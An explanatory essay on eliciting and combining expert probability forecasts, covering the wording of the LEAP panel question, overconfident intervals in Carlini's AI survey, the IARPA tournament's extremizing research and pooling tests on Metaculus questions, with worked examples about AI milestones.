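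The third question calls for a number of people. A panelist might expect 49 of the 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. (The post gives 13 at one point, but its results follow from 11.) LEAP scores by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, here about 20 people, or 35 percent. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 11 people, or 20 percent, because that outcome is more likely. Neither scoring rule makes the panelist's actual forecast, 23 percent, the best answer.

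The distortion is worse for panelists who are nearly certain. Suppose two panelists trust the panel as much as the one in the example does, and are 90 and 99 percent sure that progress will *not* be rapid. Asked for the chance of a "rapid" verdict, they should answer 27 and 21 percent. Their chances of being wrong differ tenfold, but their answers differ by only six points, because most of each answer comes from the chance that the panel is mistaken. Someone who thought rapid progress impossible would still have to answer 20 percent.

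The experts' beliefs are hard to infer from the published 23 percent. With the expectations of 49 and 11 panelists, someone who answered 23 percent to the question as worded would have given rapid progress only about a 6 percent chance. But many panelists probably misread the question and gave their own forecast, so the average mixes answers to different questions. The scenario descriptions were three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had made this mistake.

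The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in three places. It now reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and a comment on its post *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute changed that post in the same way. But the original wording had already spread, and in December 2025 the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the figure as a "23% chance".

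The institute asked panelists to predict the panel's votes because it wants to score their forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the votes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also gave the example of a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. A researcher can still learn something by asking him what his colleagues will say, and can reward him for being accurate. A commenter on the post added that researchers often use such questions because people answer more honestly when asked about others. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

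titotal accepted the last point, since the dispute concerned one of 18 questions, and agreed that some questions should be scoreable. But a single answer can't separate a panelist's view of AI from the same panelist's view of the panel. If someone says there is a 50 percent chance of a "rapid" verdict, that person may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will vote at random. The post recommends asking for the panelist's own probability first, then for the chance of each verdict, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with the panelist. The institute could score the last two, and the first would show what the expert thinks about AI. This is the better design, at the price of a longer questionnaire.

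Bouchard also had an objection that the correction didn't address. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, and Bouchard put the chance of the capabilities it described at well under 1 in 1,000. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that AI won't reach even that scenario still has to divide 100 percent among the three. This isn't a contradiction, because the institute asked which scenario would be the best match, but that person can't record their most confident forecast on the form.

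### Intervals that most people had to miss

At the end of 2024 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most quantities he asked for a range that the reader was 90 percent sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) published the responses in February 2025 and showed that they were overconfident, although none of the questions had resolved yet.

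One question was what share of the human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini counted how many readers' ranges contained each possible answer. No answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half the readers were certain to be wrong. A reader who had no idea could have given a range of 0 to 100 percent, which would have contained any answer.

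No possible answer falls within more than half of the readers' ranges. So whatever the probability of each answer, the ranges have on average at most a 50% chance of containing the truth, although the readers claimed 90%. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all of his questions, which fits older evidence that people's ranges are far too narrow.

Some readers' forecasts were already wrong when they answered. A few gave ranges that ended below 50 percent, though OpenAI's o1 model could probably already beat half the competitors in some contests. Others put the value of the leading AI companies between 300 and 500 billion dollars with 90 percent confidence. One reader gave a range of 2 billion to 20 trillion dollars, which is less precise but more likely to contain the true value.

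Disagreement among forecasters can also reveal overconfidence on yes-or-no questions. Carlini reports that on one such question, most readers were either very confident that the event would happen or very confident that it would not. Suppose 60 people on a panel say 95 percent and 40 say 5 percent. Each of them gives a 5 percent chance of being wrong, but at least 40 of the 100 will be wrong. An organiser can calculate this as soon as the answers are in, years before the question resolves. This check can't identify which people are overconfident, and it misses overconfidence when the panel agrees on the wrong answer.

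### Asking for a forecast above 90 percent

People give different answers in odds than in percentages, so a form should show both. An expert who types 97 would see "about 32 to 1, or wrong 3 times in 100" and could revise the number. This would catch people who write 99 or 1,000,000 to 1 when they mean "very likely". Nobody tested this in these surveys, so an organiser should try it on part of a panel first. Any examples on the form should run from common events to rare ones.

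The form should also accept fractions of a percent. Commenters on the tournament's announcement gave the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 as 0.38 percent from AI, 0.074 percent from nuclear war and 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens. Rounded to whole percentages, all three become zero, which hides a 38-fold difference between the largest and the smallest. Similarly, an expert who believes 99.7 percent must enter either 99, which more than triples the implied chance of failure, or 100, which reduces it to zero.

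Another safeguard is to ask half the panel for the chance that AI will reach the milestone and the other half for the chance that it won't. If the averages are 93 and 15 percent, the chance of failure is 7 percent by the first wording and 15 percent by the second. The support company needs a fallback if that chance is above 5 percent, so it would need one either way. A company with a threshold of 10 percent should know about the discrepancy before it decides, because its decision would depend on the wording.

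It is also worth asking both what level AI will reach by a given date and when it will reach a given level. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported answers to two LEAP questions about the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but when asked for the date, the median expert said 2030. Members of the public forecast 3 hours by the end of 2026, a pace that leads to eight hours about a year later, but they gave 2037 as the date. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may never have compared the two answers,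 and an organiser who sees such a gap can ask them about it.

Experts should estimate separately how likely it is that the question resolves wrongly. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that an AI system will do a company's customer support, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the judge will get the outcome wrong. The chance that the question resolves "yes" is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1 percent, so an expert who wants a good score should report 94. If the company reads that as a 6 percent chance that the system fails, it will pay for a fallback that isn't justified by the 1 percent chance of failure the expert actually expects.

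## The US intelligence forecasting tournament and extremizing, 2011 to 2015

After collecting forecasts, an organiser has to combine them, and may want to push the pooled figure closer to 0 or 100 percent before reporting it. Most of the evidence on whether to do this comes from a tournament run between 2011 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA paid academic teams to forecast world events and scored their forecasts.

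### Thousands of volunteers and a daily score

Five teams entered, and each built its own website and recruited its own forecasters. They all answered identical questions, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). One team, the Good Judgment Project, came from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that after two years the project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

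IARPA wrote the questions, which had to be precise enough for a judge to settle. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012, and another whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average. IARPA wanted hard questions, so it avoided events it thought were less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent likely.

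In the first three years, 2,860 of the project's volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. Nearly all had a university degree and about a quarter had a doctorate, but the project did not select them for knowledge of the subjects. It paid them $150 to $250 a year if they made at least 25 forecasts, and most spent several hours a week on the work. The project assigned them at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability.

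Volunteers could change a forecast at any time, and each forecast stood until they changed it or the question resolved. The project scored every day's forecast with the Brier score and published the rankings. If an event happened, a volunteer who had said 70 percent for the first half of the time the question was open and 90 percent for the second half averaged 0.05, compared with 0.09 for staying at 70 percent throughout. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) explains that the tournament's own scores were twice as large because they counted the error on both outcomes.

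At the end of each year the project named its top 2 percent of forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had ranked high by luck. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the superforecasters' average Brier score over all four years as 0.093, against 0.153 for all forecasters and 0.189 for people who worked alone without training.

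### Why the average was underconfident

When the project averaged its volunteers' probabilities, the results were too close to 50 percent. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute this to noise and missing evidence.

Noise is the random error in how people turn a feeling of certainty into a number. Near the ends of the probability scale, it pulls averages toward the middle. Suppose the evidence justifies 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1. One forecaster gives odds ten times too low, 9.9 to 1, and another gives odds ten times too high, 990 to 1. Their probabilities are 90.8 and 99.9 percent, and the average, 95.4 percent, implies a chance of failure more than four times too high. Averaging the log-odds gives 99 percent, because equal errors in opposite directions cancel on that scale. Noise doesn't affect the median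 of a large group either, as long as people are equally likely to err in each direction.

Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median too. Their explanation is that forecasters know they haven't seen all the evidence. Someone who has read two reports pointing the same way may think the reports alone justify 90 percent, but say 75 in case other evidence points the opposite way. That is sensible for one person, but if many people have read different reports and all say 75, the group has much more evidence than any one member took into account.

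Under their model, a forecaster starts at 50 percent and multiplies the log-odds that the evidence suggests by a number c below 1. The more evidence seems to be missing, the smaller c is. The organiser undoes this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1/c, so if everyone has halved their log-odds, the factor is 2. Missing evidence affects the median, the average and the log-odds pool alike, whereas noise affects mainly the average. The best factor for the median therefore measures how far forecasters moved their estimates toward 50 percent, and any further adjustment the average needs is due to noise.

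Baron and colleagues calculated the best factors for 80 two-outcome questions from the tournament's first year. For each question, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each factor to a pooled forecast of 90 percent.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Fall in Brier score | 90 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
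| More expert half | Average | 2.43 | 21% | 99.5% |
| More expert half | Median | 1.78 | 9% | 98.0% |
| Less expert half | Average | 3.08 | 29% | 99.9% |
| Less expert half | Median | 2.34 | 17% | 99.4% |

People who rated themselves more expert needed less correction, as the theory predicts, because they should feel they are missing less information. Their factor of 1.78 implies that they had stated 56 percent of the log-odds that the group's evidence justified, compared with 43 percent for the others. After the correction, the half who rated themselves less expert scored slightly better than the other half.

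The gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the factors using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. They also dropped a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50 percent. Extremizing does the most harm on such questions. One question in 81 could not have erased the gain, but an organiser can't know in advance which questions a panel will get wrong.

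### Deriving the extremized log-odds pool

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, started from the individual forecasts instead of the average. They used a logit (log-odds) model of how experts arrive at their probabilities to derive a pooling formula with one adjustable number. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, used the same kind of model for forecasts that change over time.

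Let X be the log-odds that someone with all the group's evidence would give. Forecaster i states log-odds of

Yᵢ = bX + eᵢ

where b is a bias that all the forecasters share and eᵢ is that person's random error. If b is below 1, the group is underconfident, and if b is above 1, it is overconfident. The errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and the same spread for everyone.

The organiser sees the stated log-odds and wants the value of X that makes them most likely. With normal errors, that is the value that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, (Y₁ − bX)² + … + (Yₙ − bX)². The sum is smallest when bX equals M, the mean of the stated log-odds, so the best estimate of X is M/b. Writing d for 1/b, the pooled probability is

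P = 1/(1 + e^(−dM))

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to the power d, so d = 1 gives the plain log-odds pool and d above 1 gives the extremized one. For example, forecasts of 90 and 99 percent have pooled odds of 29.8 to 1, which become 891 to 1, or 99.9 percent, when d is 2.

The organiser can't choose the extremizing factor d from a single question. Average log-odds of 2.20 could come from an unbiased group whose evidence is worth 2.20, or from a group whose evidence is worth 4.40 but who state only half of that. The organiser therefore needs a set of resolved questions, and picks the d that would have given the best average score on them.

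### How much the correction was worth

Satopää and colleagues tested the extremized log-odds pool on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 world events. It beat the plain log-odds pool, which beat both the average of probabilities and the median. The extremizing factors that gave the best Brier scores were between 1.16 and 3.92. The Good Judgment Project used the method in the tournament, giving more weight to forecasters with better records and then extremizing the result.

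The choice of factor within this range matters a great deal near certainty. A factor of 1.16 turns a pooled 90 percent into about 93 percent, or a 1 in 14 chance of failure. A factor of 3.92 turns it into 99.98 percent, or about 1 in 5,500. With its 5 percent threshold, the support company would keep its human team if it used the smaller factor and lay the team off if it used the larger. Its decision changes at a factor of 1.34, near the bottom of the range.

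The Brier score also gives little guidance on which factor to use for forecasts near certainty, because it improves most when forecasts in the middle of the scale improve. Suppose the organiser multiplies the log-odds by 2.43 and the event happens. A pooled forecast of 70 percent becomes 88.7 percent, which lowers its Brier score by 0.077. A pooled forecast of 95 percent becomes 99.9 percent, which lowers its score by 0.0025, about a thirtieth as much. A factor fitted to 80 questions is therefore fitted mostly to the forecasts of 60 to 80 percent.

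The extremizing factor can still be too high for near-certain forecasts. If events that the extremized pool puts at 99.5 percent happen 97 percent of the time, the average Brier score is only 2 percent worse than an accurate forecast would get, but the average log score is 22 percent worse. An organiser who cares about the difference between 97 and 99.5 percent should therefore use the log score to choose the factor, on a set of questions that includes many near-certain forecasts. The gain from extremizing also depends on the forecasters. Extremizing did not reliably help on the forecasting site Metaculus.

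### Three experts at 90 percent

The right extremizing factor depends on how much of the evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it comes up heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the same coin, both heads, it is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so no formula that uses only their forecasts can be right in both.

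The same argument applies to AI forecasts. Suppose three experts each give a 90 percent chance that an AI system will pass a safety audit by December. Before seeing any evidence, each would have said 50 percent, so each has seen evidence nine times as likely if the system will pass as if it will not.

If the experts have separate evidence, for example because one has tested the system, another has interviewed the auditors and the third has studied similar audits, the organiser should multiply the three ratios. The odds are then 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which is 99.9 percent. Averaging the forecasts would be badly underconfident, even though every expert was well calibrated. If all three have read only the same test report, the report counts once and the answer stays at 90 percent.

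Most panels share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose three experts start at even odds and read the same report, which is three times as likely if the system will pass as if it will fail. Each also has independent private evidence of the same strength. Each expert reaches odds of 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is 90 percent. Combining the report with all three pieces of private evidence gives odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, which is 98.8 percent.

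| What the three experts know | Pooled odds | Pooled probability | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 9 to 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Half shared, half private | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2 |
| Entirely separate evidence | 729 to 1 | 99.9% | 3 |

If the experts have all read the same report, extremizing by a factor of 3 counts that report three times. The error is largest when the experts are already nearly certain. If they all say 99 percent because of one report, the tournament's factor of 2.43 turns their odds of 99 to 1 into about 71,000 to 1 without any new evidence.

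Extremizing usually moves a forecast away from 50 percent, but experts rarely start from a probability of 50 percent. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, describe it more precisely as moving the pooled forecast away from a reference value, such as the probability that all the forecasters would have given before they looked at their own evidence. If n experts start from log-odds L, have entirely separate evidence, and give forecasts with mean log-odds M, the pooled log-odds are nM − (n − 1)L.

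Suppose three experts each forecast a 90 percent chance that a system will pass, and they know that 90 percent of similar systems pass. None of them has learned anything useful about this system, so the pooled forecast should stay at 90. If they know instead that 95 percent of similar systems pass, each expert has found a reason for doubt. If those reasons are independent, the pooled forecast should fall to 67 percent, but extremizing away from 50 would raise it to nearly 100. An organiser should therefore ask what the experts think the base rate is before adjusting their forecasts.

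### When volunteers said 95 or 100 percent

The volunteers in the tournament were much better calibrated than the people in the Oregon experiments. Moore and colleagues compared the probability that forecasters gave their most likely outcome with how often that outcome happened. On average, forecasters gave it a probability of 65.4 percent, and it happened 63.3 percent of the time. Among people who worked alone, an hour of training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. Teams were overconfident by 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it.

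Most of the remaining overconfidence was near the top of the scale. Outcomes that the volunteers put at 95 percent happened 90 percent of the time, slightly better than the 85 percent that Friedman later reported for the project. Forecasts of 100 percent made up 7.8 percent of the total, and those outcomes happened only 84 percent of the time.

Forecasts above 95 percent were generally no more accurate than forecasts of 86 to 95 percent, and they were especially inaccurate early in a question's life. Calibration did not improve over three years of experience. People who rated themselves experts on a question weren't noticeably more accurate, although Baron and colleagues got better pooled scores in the first year by weighting people by self-rated expertise. Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters out of this analysis, so its results describe educated volunteers who took the task seriously.

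Individual forecasters can be overconfident even when their average is underconfident. The volunteers' 95 percent forecasts should have had 75 percent of their stated log-odds. If the three experts on the safety audit overstate by the same proportion, each forecast of 90 percent should be 84 percent. If their evidence is entirely separate, the factor becomes 0.75 × 3, or 2.25, and the pooled probability is 99.3 percent. If they all have the same evidence, the factor is 0.75 and the organiser should lower the pooled forecast from 90 to 84 percent, which Powell and colleagues call anti-extremizing. Baron and colleagues also found data sets in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were too extreme.

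### What rounding cost the best forecasters

The volunteers' trouble above 95 percent raises the question of whether anyone can tell 93 percent from 99. US intelligence analysts usually use phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", and official guidelines divide the probability scale into seven such ranges. Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using ranges, with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, then recalculated the Brier scores. A forecast of 99 percent, for example, became 92.9 with seven equal ranges and 75 with two.

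| Ranges | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

Friedman and colleagues measured the rise in score as a percentage on each question and then averaged the percentages. The superforecasters' scores were close to zero on many questions, so a small loss there became a huge percentage. On the median question, rounding to seven ranges raised their score by 10 percent, which is still a real loss and larger than for any other group.

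Rounding reduced accuracy most for forecasts near certainty. Rounding the superforecasters' forecasts between 86 and 100 percent to 92.9 percent raised their Brier scores by 86 percent on average and 32 percent at the median. By comparison, if a forecaster correctly gave events a 99 percent chance, rounding to 92.9 percent would raise the expected Brier score by 38 percent. The superforecasters' answers in this range contained information that is lost when they are replaced by a phrase like "almost certain."

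Across all forecasters, the same rounding worsened the average Brier score by only 3.4 percent and slightly improved the median. Under the log score, it improved the median by 7.5 percent. Most forecasters would have scored as well or better by saying 93 percent whenever they felt nearly sure.

The study does not show that superforecasters can tell 97 percent from 99. Friedman and colleagues also estimated the number of ranges beyond which finer forecasts no longer detectably improved each person's accuracy, which was 11.3 for the average superforecaster. If the ranges were equal, the top one would cover everything above about 91 percent. The test was conservative, so the true number of ranges may be higher. For the log score, they also changed every forecast of 0 or 100 percent to 1 or 99 percent, so those results cannot show whether superforecasters can tell 99 percent from 99.9.

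Forecasters who were trained, worked in teams or answered more questions tended to be more usefully precise, while education, numeracy and thinking style made little difference once Friedman and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This supports letting experts enter precise numbers, as long as the organiser judges the precision by each person's record. The difference between 95 and 98.5 percent may be meaningful when the forecast comes from someone with hundreds of scored forecasts, but probably not when it comes from a newcomer.

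### Questions that close in weeks

The forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were made on average 76 days before the question closed, and none of the questions ran for several years. Near-certain forecasts are much easier to get right when the deadline is close. Suppose a question asks whether a government will fall within 100 days, and the risk is constant and adds up to 10 percent. A forecaster should start with 90 percent on "no". If the government is still there after 90 days, only about 1 percent of risk remains, and the forecaster should say 99 percent simply because less time is left.

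Many of the tournament's questions had this form, and resolved "no" when things stayed as they were. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, gives the example of a question from September 2011 on whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months, which it did not. About 12 percent of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues analysed were made within two weeks of the close and were at 5 percent or less, or 95 percent or more.

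An expert who gives a 99 percent chance that an AI milestone won't arrive by 2035 can't base that confidence on how little time is left. The forecast is more like the extreme early forecasts that did worst in the tournament. Assuming that things will stay as they are is also a poor guide in a field where a Millennium-level proof that researchers expected in about 2054 arrived in 2026.

The case for extremizing is also weaker for forecasts of AI automation. Political forecasters in different countries may read different newspapers, but experts on AI automation mostly see the same benchmark results and announcements from a few companies. Pooling cannot remove an error they all share, and extremizing makes it worse. The organiser also cannot estimate the extremizing factor from results. The project had 87 resolved questions after its first year, while a panel on automation in the 2030s may have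 none for years.

Baron and colleagues also point out that some uncertainty is irreducible because the missing information doesn't exist yet. When forecasters give less extreme probabilities for that reason, rather than because they lack information their colleagues have, the organiser should extremize less. Much of the uncertainty about AI in ten years is probably of this kind. For example, nobody knows whether a future training method will work, and adding experts to the panel won't reveal it.

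To find out which kind of uncertainty a panel has, Baron and colleagues suggest also asking each forecaster how likely they would be to get the answer right if they had all the available information. An expert who answers 90 percent to the original question and 97 percent to this one believes that other people know something important. If the other experts give the same answers and name different sources, an extremizing factor of about 1.6 is reasonable, since the log-odds of 97 percent are about 1.6 times those of 90 percent. An expert who says 90 percent both times thinks that nobody has the missing information, and the organiser should leave that forecast at 90 percent. Baron and colleagues expect the answers to be noisy, because people have to guess what they don't know.

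## Extremizing and capping on the Metaculus forecasting site

The tournament evidence for extremizing comes from one project, which recruited and paid its own forecasters. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast questions about politics, science and technology, allows a test under different conditions, because its users pick their own questions and can usually see the crowd's forecast.

### Pooling rules on 899 resolved questions

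In 2021 Jaime Sevilla calculated how several pooling rules would have scored on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A typical question had about 80 forecasters. Some forecasts were much older than others, so Sevilla followed the site's practice of giving newer ones more weight. The nth forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so in a crowd of 100 the newest forecast counts 2.7 times as much as the 81st.

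| Pool | Brier score | Log score | Typical probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 67.6% |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 68.3% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 69.1% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 | 70.5% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 | 71.2% |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 | 52.1% |

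The last column restates the log score as the geometric mean of the probabilities that each rule gave to the actual outcomes. The simple pools rank in the same order as in the tournament, but the differences are small. Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice between simple pools. Without it, the log-odds pool's log score rises from 0.370 to 0.410, which is worse than the score of the weighted average of probabilities.

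The log-odds pool's better Brier score is a little surprising. Neyman and a co-author showed which pool guarantees the largest improvement over reporting the forecast of one expert picked at random. For the Brier score, it is the average of probabilities. If two experts say 90 and 99 percent, averaging beats a random pick by 0.002 on average, whether or not the event happens. For the log score, it is the log-odds pool, which beats a random pick by 0.025 on average in either case. These guarantees are not based on how experts' errors actually behave, and on Metaculus the log-odds pool did better under both scores.

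The choice of pooling method matters most when forecasts are close to 0 or 100 percent. Sevilla simulated groups of ten forecasts and found that when nearly all the forecasts were between 10 and 90 percent, the average and the log-odds pool usually differed by at most 3 points. When the forecasts ranged from 0.7 to 99.2 percent, the two pools differed by up to 18 points. This may explain why a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the two pools. The individual answers were all between 5 and 95 percent.

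In the first attempt at extremizing on Metaculus data, Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's work, tried a factor of 2.5 on about 850 questions. That was close to 2.43, the best factor for averages of the more expert forecasters in the tournament's first year. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. The factor helped in the middle of the scale and hurt near the ends, where the log score penalizes misses heavily. Sevilla then tried smaller factors and found that about 1.55 worked best. The data recorded forecasts only from 1 to 99 percent, so neither test can show what happens above 99 percent.

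### Extremizing away from the base rate

Sevilla's best rule doesn't extremize away from 50 percent. It moves the pool away from the base rate, using the formula

pooled log-odds = b + d(M − b)

where M is the mean of the forecasters' log-odds, b is the log-odds of the base rate and d is the extremizing factor. If the base rate is 50 percent, b is zero and this is ordinary extremizing. With d equal to n, it is the previous section's formula for n experts with separate evidence.

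Of the 899 questions, 36 percent resolved "yes", which makes b equal to −0.58. If d is 1.73, a pooled forecast of 45 percent falls to 41 when the organiser extremizes away from 50 percent, but rises to 52 when the organiser extremizes away from 36 percent. The crowd had found reasons to think the event more likely than usual, and the second method moves the forecast further in that direction. The second method also moves a pool of 90 percent to 98.6 instead of 97.8, and a pool of 10 percent to 3.3 instead of 2.2. With a base rate below 50 percent, confident "yes" forecasts should move further than confident "no" forecasts.

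Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden worked out how large the factor should be. For n forecasters it is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

which gives 1 for a single forecaster, 1.29 for two, 1.42 for three, 1.62 for ten and 1.72 for a hundred. It approaches √3, or 1.73, as the group grows.

The formula gives the extremizing factor that performs best in the worst case, in which an adversary sees the organiser's rule and then chooses what each expert knows to make that rule do as badly as possible. It assumes that the organiser knows what everyone would have forecast before seeing any evidence, and that experts' information has diminishing returns, so each new expert adds less to a large group than to a small one. Diminishing returns can fail when facts matter only in combination. For example, one expert may know that an AI system runs only on one supplier's chips, and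 another may know that the supplier is about to close. Together they have a very good reason for doubt, though neither has one alone.

Some assumption about how the forecasters' evidence is related is unavoidable. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies the worst case for two well-calibrated forecasters under squared error. If their evidence is independent given the true outcome, a rule that combines log-odds comes close to the best possible guarantee. If their evidence can be related in any way, no rule has a better guarantee than answering 50 percent every time.

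Neyman had reservations about Sevilla applying the factor to log-odds, because the proof is about directly averaging estimates of a quantity, such as a price. Neyman also thought that organisers should ultimately choose the factor from data. On the Metaculus questions, with a base rate of 50 percent, the formula's factor did about as well as the factor of 1.55 that Sevilla had picked by looking at the answers. Their log scores were 0.351 and 0.350.

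The further gain from using 36 percent depends on hindsight, since nobody knew that figure until the questions had resolved. But the share of "yes" outcomes seems fairly stable. In 2026 Metaculus put it at about 30 percent for its main questions and 33 percent for a tournament that spring. An organiser who had used the previous year's figure would have been close.

When the base rate is above the pooled forecast, the same formula lowers the forecast, as it did for the safety audit. Suppose a panel gives a 95 percent chance that a company's next AI model will beat its predecessor on some benchmark, and 98 percent of past models did. Extremizing away from the base rate by a factor of 1.73 lowers the forecast to 90.5 percent, while extremizing away from 50 percent by the same factor raises it to 99.4 percent. The chance of failure is 9.5 percent using the base rate and 0.6 percent using 50 percent,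 so the support company, with its threshold of 5 percent, would keep its human team only if it used the base rate.

New kinds of AI milestone often have no record from which to take a base rate. One reader of Sevilla's analysis suggested getting a reference value from a second group of people who are trained in calibration but know little about the subject, and who answer without doing much research. Their pooled answer would represent what a sensible person believes before seeing the experts' evidence. Another suggestion was to reuse the crowd's earlier forecast on the same question. Either would be easy to add to an AI panel, but neither has been tested.

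### A crowd that stopped being underconfident

Simon M objected that the gains from extremizing came from the crowd's underconfidence, which Metaculus users had since largely corrected. By the site's own measure, the crowd was underconfident by 22 percent before 2020 and by 4 percent afterwards. Extremizing always improves past forecasts that were underconfident, but it improves new ones only if the crowd is still underconfident, and forecasters who see their results may become less so.

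Suppose an organiser fits an extremizing factor of 1.5 to old questions, and the crowd then becomes perfectly calibrated. When the crowd forecasts 95 percent, the organiser reports 98.8 percent, but the events still happen 95 percent of the time. The expected Brier score on those questions is 3 percent worse than without extremizing, and the expected log score is 17 percent worse. When the crowd forecasts 99 percent, the organiser reports about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the event won't happen, instead of 1 in 100.

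One remedy is to keep refitting the extremizing factor. Sevilla replied to the objection by noting that a factor of 1.5 had still helped on the latest 330 questions, and gave about a 70 percent chance that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions would beat the plain log-odds pool over the next 100. Simon M then ran a rolling test, applying the best factor for the previous 100 questions to each new question. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this method performed almost the same as the median and the plain pool, and Simon M offered to bet against Sevilla at 70 percent odds.

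The rolling test is better evidence for deciding what to do next, because it uses only what the organiser would have known at the time. It suggests that the benefit of extremizing had mostly disappeared on Metaculus. Simon M also pointed out that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's forecasts. A user who moves from 80 to 88 percent after seeing the crowd at 90 has already included some of the evidence that extremizing is meant to add.

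### When the pool should be less extreme

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, also measure extremizing from the base rate. They argue that it is needed because each expert's forecast combines the base rate with private evidence, so the average of several forecasts gives the base rate too much weight.

Evidence that the experts share is a reason to extremize less, and its effect can be strong enough that the right forecast is *less* extreme than the average. In one of their examples, experts forecast the chance that a borrower will default. They start out treating every default rate as equally likely, so an expert who has seen some past loans should forecast (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2). One expert has seen two defaults and forecasts 75 percent. Another has seen one default and one repayment and forecasts 50 percent. The average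 is 62.5 percent.

If the two experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right forecast is 4/6, or 66.7 percent. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Two of the three loans then defaulted, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 60 percent. Pooling the same two reports therefore requires extremizing if the experts saw different loans, and the opposite if they had one in common.

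The loan model is also a reason for caution near certainty. Suppose two experts have each watched eight AI releases arrive on time, with no overlap, and each uses this formula to give the next one a 90 percent chance. Together they have seen 16 out of 16, which justifies 17/18, or 94.4 percent. In the safety audit of the previous section, two experts at 90 percent with separate evidence justified 98.8 percent. Separate evidence can add up quickly when it is about whether one particular system will pass, but it adds up slowly when it is about how often such things succeed, because the next one could fail even if the true rate were known. Much of what experts know about AI deadlines is about how often they are met.

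Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted a more flexible pooling rule to three machine-learning models' forecasts for about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars. Of the loans, 8.5 percent defaulted, and 12.3 percent of the cars were bad purchases. The fitted rule made the average forecast more extreme in about 80 percent of cases and less extreme in the rest. It beat an extremized log-odds pool by 0.0002 to 0.0003 in log score, so the extra flexibility helped very little on these data. They also note that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters, who share what they know.

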